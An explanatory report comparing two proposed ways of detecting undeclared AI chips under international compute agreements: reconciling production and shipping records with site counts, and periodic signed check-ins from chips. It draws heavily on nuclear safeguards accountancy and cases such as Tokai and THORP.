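# Detecting undeclared AI chips: production reconciliation compared with attestation check-ins

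## What is an undeclared AI chip, and what are the two ways of noticing one?

An undeclared AI chip is a working processor, of the kind used to train or run large AI models, whose location is unknown to the body that polices an agreement on AI computing. No such body exists yet. Several groups of researchers have drafted agreements that would create one, and each draft has to address undeclared chips, because a limit on computing means little if a government or company can hide a few thousand processors. Researchers have proposed two ways of noticing such chips. One gathers chips into known buildings and compares factory and shipping records with what inspectors count there, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. The other leaves chips with their owners and requires each chip to send a signed message at set intervals, so that a chip that stops sending messages is treated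 as possibly diverted.

### Why agreements on AI count chips

AI chips, or AI accelerators, carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

These chips differ a great deal in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on specifications, and real performance can differ. The conversion also leaves out the number of physical chips, which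 matters for detection because fewer chips are easier to move. A thousand H100-equivalents could be a thousand H100s or about 435 TPUv7s.

Regulators would rather limit what an AI system can do than the hardware behind it, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use computation as a proxy in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Operations are hard to observe from outside, but the chips that perform them are expensive and specialised, and they come from a narrow supply chain in which one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the leading ones.

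A cap on unmonitored chips then limits the speed of unmonitored computing. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days, though real clusters would take longer because they lose efficiency when chips work together.

The stand-in becomes less reliable over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so they also want limits on research. Anyone relying on chip limits alone would have to look for smaller and smaller diversions.

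### Consolidation and the dispersed regime

Under consolidation, AI chips in clusters above a small size (more than 16 H100-equivalents, in the draft treaty) must sit in declared sites, which are facilities that a government has reported to the inspecting body and opened to its monitoring. Any covered chip found elsewhere is a violation, whatever its owner does with it. Inspectors keep a chip register, which records the identity, holder and location of every known chip. They also carry out reconciliation, which means using production, shipment and destruction records to work out how many chips should exist, then comparing that number with their count at the sites. Chips that should exist according to the records but that no count has found make up the unaccounted balance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this approach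 technically feasible now. The difficulty is political, because foreign inspectors need access to data centres. Owners would lose less than one might expect, because large data centres could stay where they are and owners of smaller collections could use their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do.

In a dispersed regime, chips stay with the companies and universities that bought them instead of in special buildings, and a mechanism on or beside each chip does part of the inspectors' work. The chip signs a message with a secret key stored inside it, and a distant computer verifies the signature, which proves the chip's identity and state. This signed message is called an attestation. A check-in is an attestation due at set intervals, and it can include evidence of location, such as the time a signal takes to reach servers in known places. When a known chip misses a check-in, the verifier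 waits for a grace period and then raises an alarm.

Attestation check-ins don't require anyone to enter a building, and they may reveal to a government only roughly where a chip is. Their weak point is the chip's key, because, as Scher and Thiergart explain, anyone who extracts it can make another device pose as the registered chip. In 2024 they estimated that secure versions were at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues still thought two to five years was the relevant estimate for a version that could withstand a competent state, although weaker versions might take only months.

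Researchers also disagree about whether check-ins could ever replace finding the chips. Scher and Thiergart allow that strong mechanisms might one day let a regulator govern a chip remotely, making its location irrelevant. Scher and colleagues are more doubtful about existing chips, because an owner whose chips nobody has located can decline to install the new firmware. The two approaches can also be used in sequence. The Secure Chips Agreement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with unique identifiers and a registry, then adds custody records and random audits, and later adds on-chip location verification.

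### Five routes out of sight

Diversion is the movement of a chip out of the regime's sight. Some undeclared chips are never diverted, because the regime never saw them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into finding existing chips, steering new ones into monitored facilities and preventing misuse of the chips already there. It is useful to distinguish five routes by which a chip can go missing, because they leave different traces.

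1. Chips never listed at the start. The opening inventory, the list of chips in existence when the regime begins, omits some by mistake or by design. No later count falls short and no expected check-in fails to arrive. A trace may survive in old sales records, if they add up to more chips than owners have declared. Otherwise the signal has to come from outside both methods, from electricity use or a whistleblower.
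2. Chips diverted between factory and site. Reconciliation shows a shipment with no matching receipt. In a dispersed regime the chip never sends its first check-in, which is informative only if the factory registered the chip and someone set a date for that first message.
3. Chips removed from a site. The next count comes up short, or a camera or broken seal gives the removal away earlier. With check-ins, the chip either falls silent or, if its new holder connects it, sends a message with the wrong location.
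4. Chips that stay in place under a false identity. A working H100 might sit in a rack under the entry for a weaker model, or a device with a copied key might send check-ins on its behalf while the real chip does something else. The total still balances and the messages still arrive. An inspector who tests the hardware could notice, and so could a verifier who receives messages from two devices with the same key, or response times that do not fit the stated location.
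5. Chips from secret production. These have no shipping record and no key known to the verifier. Signals lie further up the supply chain, in purchases of lithography machines, memory and packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert factory for frontier chips is infeasible at present, because of its size and complexity, and expect this protection to weaken if smaller amounts of computing become dangerous.

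Secret production can be as simple as a known factory making more chips than it declares. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a registry whose entries inspectors would compare with factories' output logs, customs papers and large users' purchase data. This comparison can reveal a chip that its holder never declared. Check-ins cannot, because a verifier only notices a missing message if it was expecting one.

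### Delay, probability and false alarms

A shop with 200 boxed pairs of headphones on its shelves illustrates the terms used to compare the two methods. The owner could do a stocktake once a month, or could fit each box with a tag that transmits every hour and treat a missed transmission as a theft.

Detection probability is the chance that a loss of a given size raises an alarm. If a thief has emptied ten of the 200 boxes and the owner opens 20 at random, the chance of finding an empty one is about 66%. If the thief has emptied only one, the chance is 10%. A claim that a method "detects theft" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the size of the theft.

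Detection delay is the time from the loss to the alarm. If a thief steals headphones the day after a full stocktake, almost a month passes before the next one reveals the loss. If the tag leaves with the headphones and stops transmitting, the alarm comes within about an hour, plus the grace period.

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has been stolen. It can happen because the owner miscounts or enters a delivery twice, or because a tag's battery dies. If batteries die often, the owner will probably start waiting a day before calling the police. That removes some false alarms but adds a day to the detection delay for every real theft.

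A thief can also choose the pace, either emptying a shelf in one night (abrupt diversion) or taking a pair of boxes every few days (protracted diversion). Slow theft works against a stocktake if the owner is used to being out by one or two and writes off small differences. It helps less against tags, because the tag on each stolen box stops checking in, however few boxes are taken that week. The thief's best hope is that the owner blames dead batteries.

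### The reference case

This report compares the two regimes using the same invented numbers, which don't describe any real country, treaty or inventory. The reference case has 1,000,000 registered H100-equivalents, each treated as one chip. Under consolidation, 40 declared sites hold 25,000 chips each, while under the dispersed regime many owners hold the same million chips. Someone diverts 1,000 chips, either all at once or at 10 a day for 100 days.

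The scale of this example is at least plausible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so the imaginary register covers at most about a fifteenth of that. The diverted chips are 0.1% of the register, or 4% of one site if they all come from there. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so the diverted chips would cost about $31 million, a trivial sum for a state.

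A thousand chips are also hard to find once they are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility housing them would draw about 1 megawatt and have cooling equipment like that on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Data centres above 10 megawatts are reliably visible in satellite images, but the image classifier Koopmanschap and Barten cite missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. Detection therefore depends mostly on noticing that the chips are missing.

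The 10^24 limit roughly indicates how fast that has to happen. If the chips were all diverted at once, they could reach it in the 12 days already mentioned. A cheat who takes 10 chips a day and trains on whatever has arrived would reach it around day 48, with fewer than 500 chips. Both times are lower bounds because they assume the chips work together with no loss of efficiency, and both would change with a different limit.

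### The nearest thing to a trial

Neither regime is in force internationally, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their own draft does not exist. National export controls do exist. The United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, revising the rules several times. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers still brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

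This leakage has prompted proposals that resemble both regimes. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, assesses location verification as a way to enforce the controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some mechanism for tracking exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill leaves room for facility inspections, company assurances or location signals. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the March 2026 version, which counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one acceptable mechanism. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a periodic audit need not be a surprise, and that an owner with warning can move the evidence. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher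 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its own tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

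Export controls differ from an international agreement in two ways that affect how well their lessons apply. First, the bill would cover chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, but about 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. An agreement between rival powers would have to count those chips too. Second, a smuggler usually has to hide chips from the government that controls the records, while under an international agreement that government may be the one hiding them.

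## How does nuclear accountancy detect missing material, and how well has it worked?

Nuclear inspectors have long had to check the records of governments that might be hiding something. Under safeguards agreements, countries let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they are not diverting civilian uranium or plutonium to weapons. IAEA inspectors look for missing material mainly through accountancy, which, like reconciliation for chips, compares the records with what is actually there. The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines the terms used in this work.

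### The material balance

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into zones and measures what enters and leaves each one. Periodically, usually once a year, the operator also measures everything inside, and inspectors verify the result. Four numbers then give the balance:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the physical inventory. The book inventory is the starting inventory plus receipts minus shipments. Receipts include every increase, such as plutonium that forms inside a reactor, and shipments include every decrease, such as radioactive decay and measured waste.

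A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. If a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives another 8,000 kg in used fuel, ships 7,950 kg and holds 230 kg at the end, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kg. Whether that should worry anyone depends on how accurately the plant can measure its plutonium.

Most reactors are what the IAEA calls item facilities, where nuclear material stays in sealed, individually identifiable objects such as fuel assemblies. Inspectors count the objects and check their identities, so material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero. Any other result would be very worrying, because it means either a mistake in the records or missing material. Having more assemblies means more counting but adds no measurement error.

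A reprocessing plant is a bulk facility, where the material is a liquid, gas or powder that staff have to weigh and analyse. Measurement errors are roughly proportional to the quantity measured, so they grow with the plant's throughput. Some material also sticks to pipes and equipment and is difficult to measure until someone takes the equipment apart. The IAEA therefore expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be non-zero at bulk facilities, and sometimes negative, when the operator measures more material than the books record.

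Chips have serial numbers, so accounting for them should be more like counting fuel assemblies than weighing plutonium. Counting avoids measurement error, but a facility can still deceive inspectors. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes dummy fuel assemblies, false shipping records and material borrowed from another facility until the inspectors leave. Someone hiding chips could try the equivalent of each.

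### How much, how soon and how sure

The IAEA measures diversions in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20% enrichment.

How soon inspectors need to notice a loss depends on the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. Assuming the country has already built the facilities, tested the processes and made the other components, the IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. For chips, the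 equivalent would be the time needed to complete a forbidden training run, which is at least 12 days for the 1,000 diverted chips in the reference case.

The 2001 edition of the Glossary turned these estimates into timeliness goals. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) lists the goals for abrupt diversion as one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium outside used fuel, three months for the same materials inside it, and one year for low-enriched uranium. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives the deadline for detecting gradual diversion of the most sensitive material as one year from the start. Since then the IAEA has increasingly planned safeguards country by country. The current edition describes performance targets for each country, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion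 of one significant quantity within a given period.

The best-known planning figures for detection probability come from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts. Kuperman and colleagues report that it recommended a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with a false alarm probability below 5%. The panel offered its original figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and the IAEA accepted them as such, so a plant that misses them has not broken a rule.

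Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large, which would make the right figure for plutonium about 1 kg. He accepts 7 to 10 days as a fair conversion time for metal, because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He objects to the one-month detection goal because it is longer than that conversion time and still too short for diplomats to respond.

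### From a shortfall to an alarm

Each weighing or chemical analysis has two kinds of error. Random error varies from one reading to the next, and averaging repeated readings reduces it. Systematic error, such as the bias of a badly calibrated scale, stays the same until the instrument is recalibrated. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), the manual for accountancy software from Sandia National Laboratories, shows that a measured quantity Q with relative random error δr and relative systematic error δs adds Q²(δr² + δs²) to the variance of material unaccounted for (MUF). The square root of the total for receipts, shipments and both inventories is the standard deviation, σ, which indicates how large a shortfall or surplus to expect when nothing is missing. Some of the systematic error cancels, because a scale that reads heavy overstates both the opening and the closing inventory.

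The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects at each type of plant, as a relative standard deviation: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing, 4% for stores of scrap and 25% for stores of waste. These figures date from the 1970s and are based on operating experience. Critics cite the 1% figure for reprocessing as a sign of stagnation, because a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of MIT gave the same value.

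σ at the imaginary plant is 1% of 8,000 kg, or 80 kg. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the plant would show a shortfall of 20 kg or more in about 40% of years even with no theft. The 20 kg shortfall is therefore no evidence of theft, although it is two and a half times the significant quantity.

Inspectors raise an alarm when MUF exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1.645σ, or about 132 kg, keeps the false alarm probability at 5%. A real loss of L kilograms shifts the distribution of MUF upwards by L, so the probability of detecting it is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 − L/σ.

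| Plutonium lost during the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 64% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

The theft of one bomb's worth of plutonium, about 8 kg, barely changes the chance of an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help much. To have a 90% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss, inspectors would have to raise the alarm even in years when the plant appeared to have gained as much as 94 kg, and 88% of years with no loss would end in a false alarm.

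Measurements would have to be far better to detect a loss of 8 kg reliably. A loss must be at least 3.29σ to be detected with 95% probability at a 5% false alarm probability, so σ could be no more than about 2.4 kg. To stay within that limit, a plant with a 1% error could handle no more than about 243 kg of plutonium a year, 3% of the example's throughput.

These results are close to official ones. For a plant processing 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, the IAEA's formula gives a smallest detectable loss of 246 kg, according to Kuperman and colleagues. They say the IAEA has acknowledged that it cannot meet the 90 to 95% goal for a single significant quantity, and has adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments can achieve. They see this as lowering the standard until existing safeguards can meet it. It could also be seen as an honest account of what accountancy can do, provided that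 inspectors have other ways of noticing an 8 kg loss.

### Why slow theft is harder to see

An annual balance can take almost a year to reveal a theft. Near-real-time accountancy shortens the wait by letting inspectors calculate a balance much more often, perhaps weekly. To make this possible, the operator continually updates detailed records of the material and its measurement uncertainty, and shares them with the IAEA. A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so staff can't stop and clean out the plant for every balance. Instead, they estimate what is in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs. One system for doing this at Rokkasho, Japan's large reprocessing plant, has an uncertainty of 6%.

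The benefit depends heavily on how quickly the thief takes the material. Suppose, generously, that the imaginary plant can close a balance each week with a σ of 2 kg, and that errors in different weeks are independent. To keep the false alarm probability at 5% over the whole year, the inspectors have to set the weekly alarm threshold at about 6.2 kg. A thief who takes 8 kg in one week (abrupt diversion) has about an 82% chance of triggering an alarm. A thief who takes the same amount in 52 equal portions (protracted diversion) removes only about 150 g a week, and the chance of an alarm at any point in the year is about 6%, barely above the false alarm probability.

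Adding up the weekly results works better against slow theft. The weekly errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the yearly total is about 14 kg instead of 104 kg (52 times 2), and a test on that total detects the slow theft about 14% of the time. But the test is no better against the thief who took everything in one week, and it may detect the loss months late. In real plants the yearly total is less precise because the errors aren't independent. A miscalibrated instrument, for example, can be wrong in the same direction all year.

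Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech proved a general version of this result. As Shoman summarises it, if the loss pattern is unknown and the false alarm probability is fixed, no combination of intermediate balances is better at detecting a protracted loss than a single balance over the whole period. Dividing the plant into smaller zones doesn't help either. This conflicts with a 1990 paper by Miller, which Kuperman and colleagues report proposed weekly near-real-time accountancy to improve detection of protracted, low-level diversion. However, the proof is about the probability of detection, and frequent balances can still give an earlier warning and show where in a plant the loss occurred.

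Inspectors don't know whether a thief will take material quickly or slowly, so they use sequential tests, which examine the results as they arrive. The simplest adds up every MUF value since the start. Shoman notes that it is good at detecting slow losses that begin early, but worse at detecting those that begin later, because the sum by then contains errors from many periods.

A more elaborate test first removes the correlation between successive balances. If staff overestimate the closing inventory one week, that week's MUF comes out too low, and the next week's comes out too high because the same number is its opening inventory. The software therefore predicts each MUF from the earlier ones, subtracts the prediction and divides the difference by its standard deviation. If no material has been lost, the results are independent and vary around zero with a standard deviation of one.

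Analysts then often apply Page's test to these results. The test keeps a running score, to which each new result x is added after subtracting a small allowance k, and the score restarts at zero whenever it would become negative:

new score = max(0, old score + x − k)

An alarm follows when the score passes a set threshold. A single large loss or a long run of modest shortfalls can trigger it, while the effect of an occasional bad reading fades. According to Shoman, work since the late 1980s has shown that this combination does well against many patterns of loss. The limit that Avenhaus and Jaech found still applies, though. A thief who knows how the measurements behave can take more in the periods when errors are largest, and even the best possible test then has its lowest chance of detection.

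### What seals and cameras add

Accountancy can detect a loss only after someone measures what remains. Seals and cameras can detect the removal itself, or make another measurement unnecessary. If inspectors verify a container's contents, seal it and find the seal intact a year later, they can still rely on the earlier result. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

The seals are either passive or active. Passive seals have no electronics, and inspectors recognise each one by its number and unique markings. Active seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop, such as a fibre-optic cable, and records each time someone opens or closes it. Inspectors can read some active seals remotely, which cuts the delay from months to the time between data checks. Where material is difficult to measure again, they normally use two independent measures, so that the history isn't lost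 if one fails.

A broken seal doesn't prove theft, because staff may break one by accident or in an emergency. The IAEA settles the question by measuring the material again, so seals and cameras work best where the material is easy to count. In a reprocessing plant, inspectors can seal tanks of plutonium solution and film the pool that holds the used fuel, but Kuperman and colleagues point out that seals and cameras can't cover large parts of the plant because it has so many pipes, valves and pumps.

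### Tokai and THORP

Two cases show how these methods perform in countries that were not suspected of cheating. The first is Japan's older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, which opened in 1977. In January 2003 the Japanese government admitted that the plant had separated 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than the incoming fuel should have contained. This shipper-receiver difference equalled about 25 significant quantities, or nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed.

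A few months later the government cut the figure to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay into americium. Kuperman and colleagues question how the figures could be so precise when waste and casings are so difficult to measure. A rough check suggests that the revision brought the shortfall within ordinary error. The percentages imply a lifetime total of about 7,000 kg, so a 1% error that always ran in the same direction would be about 70 kg. The original shortfall was about three times that. The result depends largely on the waste estimate, which the government published 26 years after the plant opened.

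A separate plant at Tokai, which made plutonium fuel, had a similar problem. Powder collected in its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle plutonium, and by 1994 its MUF had reached about 69 kg. The instrument built to measure the trapped powder had an uncertainty of about 15%, so even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out the diversion of 8 kg. It wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. The clean-up cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator announced that MUF was below 10 kg, which could still include a diversion of 8 kg.

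The second case is THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England. A pipe began to leak where it fed one of the tanks in which staff measured incoming plutonium. Over about eight months, 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel escaped into the plant. The fuel contained an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, or about 24 significant quantities. In March 2005 the operator's safeguards staff noticed an unusual shipper-receiver difference, and about a month later the company found the leak.

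The leak was an unplanned test of the accounts, which register missing material whether it has leaked or been stolen. In 2001 the operator and inspectors from Euratom, the European body that applied safeguards there, had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as fully operational. Euratom's deadline for detecting a loss of one significant quantity was one month. Kuperman and colleagues conclude that even the most advanced safeguards cannot come close to the official standard. The company's own review of the leak had already acknowledged that the accounts gave no timely warning, explaining that the system was designed to provide overall balances, not to track material in real time. The company later recommended adding a system that would detect such losses promptly. The case also provides some evidence for accountancy, because the accounts gave the first warning of the leak after the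 plant's safety detectors, several of them faulty, had missed it.

### The dispute over large plants

Rokkasho, the plant with the 6% instrument, has the same annual throughput as the imaginary example. Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's safeguards project there, has published the same calculation, in which a 1% uncertainty on 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. She put the real uncertainty at perhaps 0.7 to 0.8% and acknowledged that this was still far from the detection goal. At 0.7%, a yearly balance would have about a 7% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss.

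Critics conclude that safeguards at such plants cannot meet the promised standard. Cochran calculates that a government with a large reprocessing plant could take a bomb's worth of plutonium in about a month without detection, and one with a pilot plant a tenth the size could do so in a year. Kuperman and colleagues, including Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, want governments to stop building and expanding such plants until safeguards can meet their goals.

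The IAEA defends accountancy by saying it was never meant to work alone. Johnson argued that the large uncertainty is the reason for extra measures, including random inspections at short notice. The IAEA also assesses each country as a whole and maps the steps that country would need to take to build a bomb. Someone who diverts plutonium oxide still has to convert it to metal, and inspectors may find where. In 2004 the advisory group judged the IAEA's inspection criteria basically sound.

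The critics reply that this approach relies on finding every secret facility, and that the extra measures at Rokkasho were not yet in place when they wrote in 2014. The IAEA also argues that the risk of early detection deters governments, even if nobody can measure the effect. This argument is weak for yearly balances at a large plant, where an alarm is almost as likely in a year without a theft as in a year with one. It is stronger where seals, cameras and surprise visits supplement the accounts.

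The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, sponsored much of this criticism. It hosted the conference where Cochran presented his paper, helped to fund the work of Kuperman and colleagues, and commissioned Roberts (2012), *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*. The arithmetic doesn't depend on who paid for it, and Johnson's figures support it. But the judgement that the plants should not be built also depends on how much the other measures add, and the critics offer no comparable numbers for that.

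Roberts writes that in the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, the IAEA appeared to formally meet its timeliness goals but detected only one violation, in North Korea. A material balance can be correct and on time while a government works on a bomb elsewhere, as Iraq did. Roberts also found that the number of significant quantities under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the days inspectors spent on site stayed roughly constant.

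## How would reconciling chip records with site inventories work?

An AI chip passes through several companies before it is used, and each company has commercial reasons to record what it received and sent on. Reconciliation would compare these records with what inspectors find at the declared sites.

### From wafer to rack

A chip starts as one of several dozen identical rectangles, called dies, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The factory, or fab, processes wafers in numbered lots and logs which machines each lot passes through. A test machine then presses probes against every die and stores a map of the ones that work. A packaging plant cuts up the wafer and mounts each good die in a package with stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory. After a final test, a server maker fits the packages onto boards, often eight H100s to a server, and data centre staff install the server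 in a rack.

| Step | Record it usually leaves | What inspectors could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Lot and wafer numbers, machine logs | Deliveries of blank wafers, video of key machines |
| Die | Map of working and faulty dies | Finished wafers multiplied by dies per wafer |
| Package | Which die went into which package, test result | Deliveries from memory makers |
| Server | Chip identifiers listed under a server's serial number | The packaging plant's shipments |
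| Rack | Position of each server and date of installation | Delivery notes and the inspectors' own count |

The records overlap, so a false entry in one company's books can conflict with another company's. For example, if a packaging plant received enough high-bandwidth memory for 50,000 chips but reported making only 45,000, it would have to explain the difference. Two or three companies dominate the market for this memory, so their records would cover most of the supply. Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring should begin with memory and die production, then follow the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly.

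*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that a consortium of governments monitor the chip supply chain on behalf of everyone else. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen fabs in 2023 that could make chips at 14 nanometres or better, the level AI chips need to be efficient. Packaging plants are less concentrated, so he calls for secure transport of wafers and dies, and a rule that the most recent holder is responsible for anything that goes missing. The chain of custody ends when the chip reaches its owner and its identifier goes into a directory, a form of chip register.

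A box of wafers is the most compact thing to steal. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, each with about 60 dies the size of an H100, or around 1,500 dies in total. If 70% of them work, that is enough for about 1,050 chips, slightly more than the whole diversion in the reference case. The thief would still need memory and a packaging plant to finish the chips.

Export controls don't currently provide this kind of tracking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that these controls assume authorities can check who uses a chip after its sale and notice diversion through third countries, but don't provide a way to do either.

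### The chip balance equation

The chip equivalent of the nuclear material balance is:

U = (O + P − Y − D) − (S + T + R)

U is the unaccounted balance. O is the opening inventory, P is the number of dies made since then, Y is yield loss (dies that turn out to be faulty) and D is the number of chips with a certificate of destruction. O, P, Y and D together give the number of chips that should exist. S is the number of chips counted at declared sites, T is the number in transit, including stock waiting at factories and distributors, and R is the number that owners have returned to the manufacturer and that are still there.

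An invented year that ends with the diversion in the reference case might look like this.

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory (O) | 880,000 |
| Dies made (P) | +200,000 |
| Yield loss (Y) | −60,000 |
| Certified destroyed (D) | −5,000 |
| **Should exist** | **1,015,000** |
| Counted at declared sites (S) | 999,000 |
| In transit (T) | 12,000 |
| Returned to manufacturer (R) | 3,000 |
| **Found or located** | **1,014,000** |
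| **Unaccounted balance (U)** | **1,000** |

Yield loss is the largest deduction and probably the easiest place to hide chips. The fab in this example reports 30% of its dies as faulty. If the true figure were 29.5%, 1,000 working chips would be missing from its records and would not show up in U. To prevent this, inspectors would need a list of the rejected dies and their wafer positions, and would have to test some of them or watch their destruction. Some imperfect dies are sold as slower models, so they have to be counted in the balances for those models.

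Chips in transit cause a different problem because inspectors can't find them at any site. A dishonest owner could claim that a missing chip is being shipped. Each shipment therefore needs an expected arrival date, after which any chip that hasn't arrived counts as unaccounted for.

Returns can make inventory records wrong even if everyone is honest. Suppose a site sends back a failed chip and receives a replacement. The site has the same number of chips as before, but one of the identifiers is different. If a clerk doesn't update the list of identifiers, the next inspector will look for a chip that is no longer there and find one that isn't on the list.

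### Why identity matters more than the total

Inspectors would count chips, as they count fuel assemblies, so U should be exactly zero if nobody has diverted a chip and the books are perfect. Any error would come from the records, whereas material unaccounted for (MUF) at a plutonium plant also reflects measurement error. A clerk might scan the same pallet twice, or a shipment might leave one site on 31 March and reach another on 2 April, so neither site counts it at the end of the quarter. Counts can also differ because they use different units. Nvidia's B200 joins two large dies in one package, so the fab's count of dies will be twice the packaging plant's count of chips. To avoid such mismatches, accountants should record physical chips and convert to H100-equivalents only when they check a legal limit.

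A balance of zero can also hide a diversion. Suppose a government removes 1,000 registered chips and replaces them with 1,000 unregistered chips of the same model. The total is correct, so U is zero. But if inspectors match chips one by one, they will find that 1,000 registered chips are missing and that 1,000 of the chips present were never registered. This works only if every chip has an identifier that is hard to fake.

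### Identifiers burned into silicon

Serial numbers printed on a package are easy to alter, so an identifier inside the chip is better. Naci Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes one called the Electronic Chip ID, a number that the fab writes into each die during the wafer test, before packaging. It typically encodes the lot, the wafer and the die's coordinates on the wafer.

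The fab writes the number by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon, and a blown fuse can't be restored. Someone with electrical access could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but to change it to any number they liked, they would have to remove the package, rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam and repackage the chip. Laboratories can look for signs of repackaging. Cankaya thinks they could also detect traces of the acid used to open the package, but he found no published demonstration of using this to catch tampering.

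An inspector reads the number by connecting a cheap adapter to test pins on the circuit board. The chip's package can stay closed, but the inspector needs access to the board, which in a working data centre probably means taking the server out of service.

An identifier is useful only if there is a trustworthy list to compare it with. Cankaya wants TSMC, the dominant manufacturer, to protect its production records against later changes by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them. The fingerprint would be made with a hash function, which turns any data into a short string that changes completely if the data changes at all. TSMC would hash each chip's identifier, join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, then repeat this until only one hash, the root, remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If TSMC published the root, nobody could later delete or alter an entry without producing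 a different root.

TSMC could keep the identifiers private. It could prove that a particular chip was on a list of about a million by giving an inspector the chip's identifier and 20 other hashes, because a hash tree with 20 levels has 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries. TSMC would also have to mix a random number into each entry. Otherwise, outsiders could use the pattern in the identifiers to guess them and test their guesses.

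Cankaya argues for publishing a fingerprint now because one published before any dispute would be more credible than one published during it. He also worries about insiders. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about the company's newest manufacturing process. The case shows that TSMC has had an insider problem, but not that anyone could have changed its production records.

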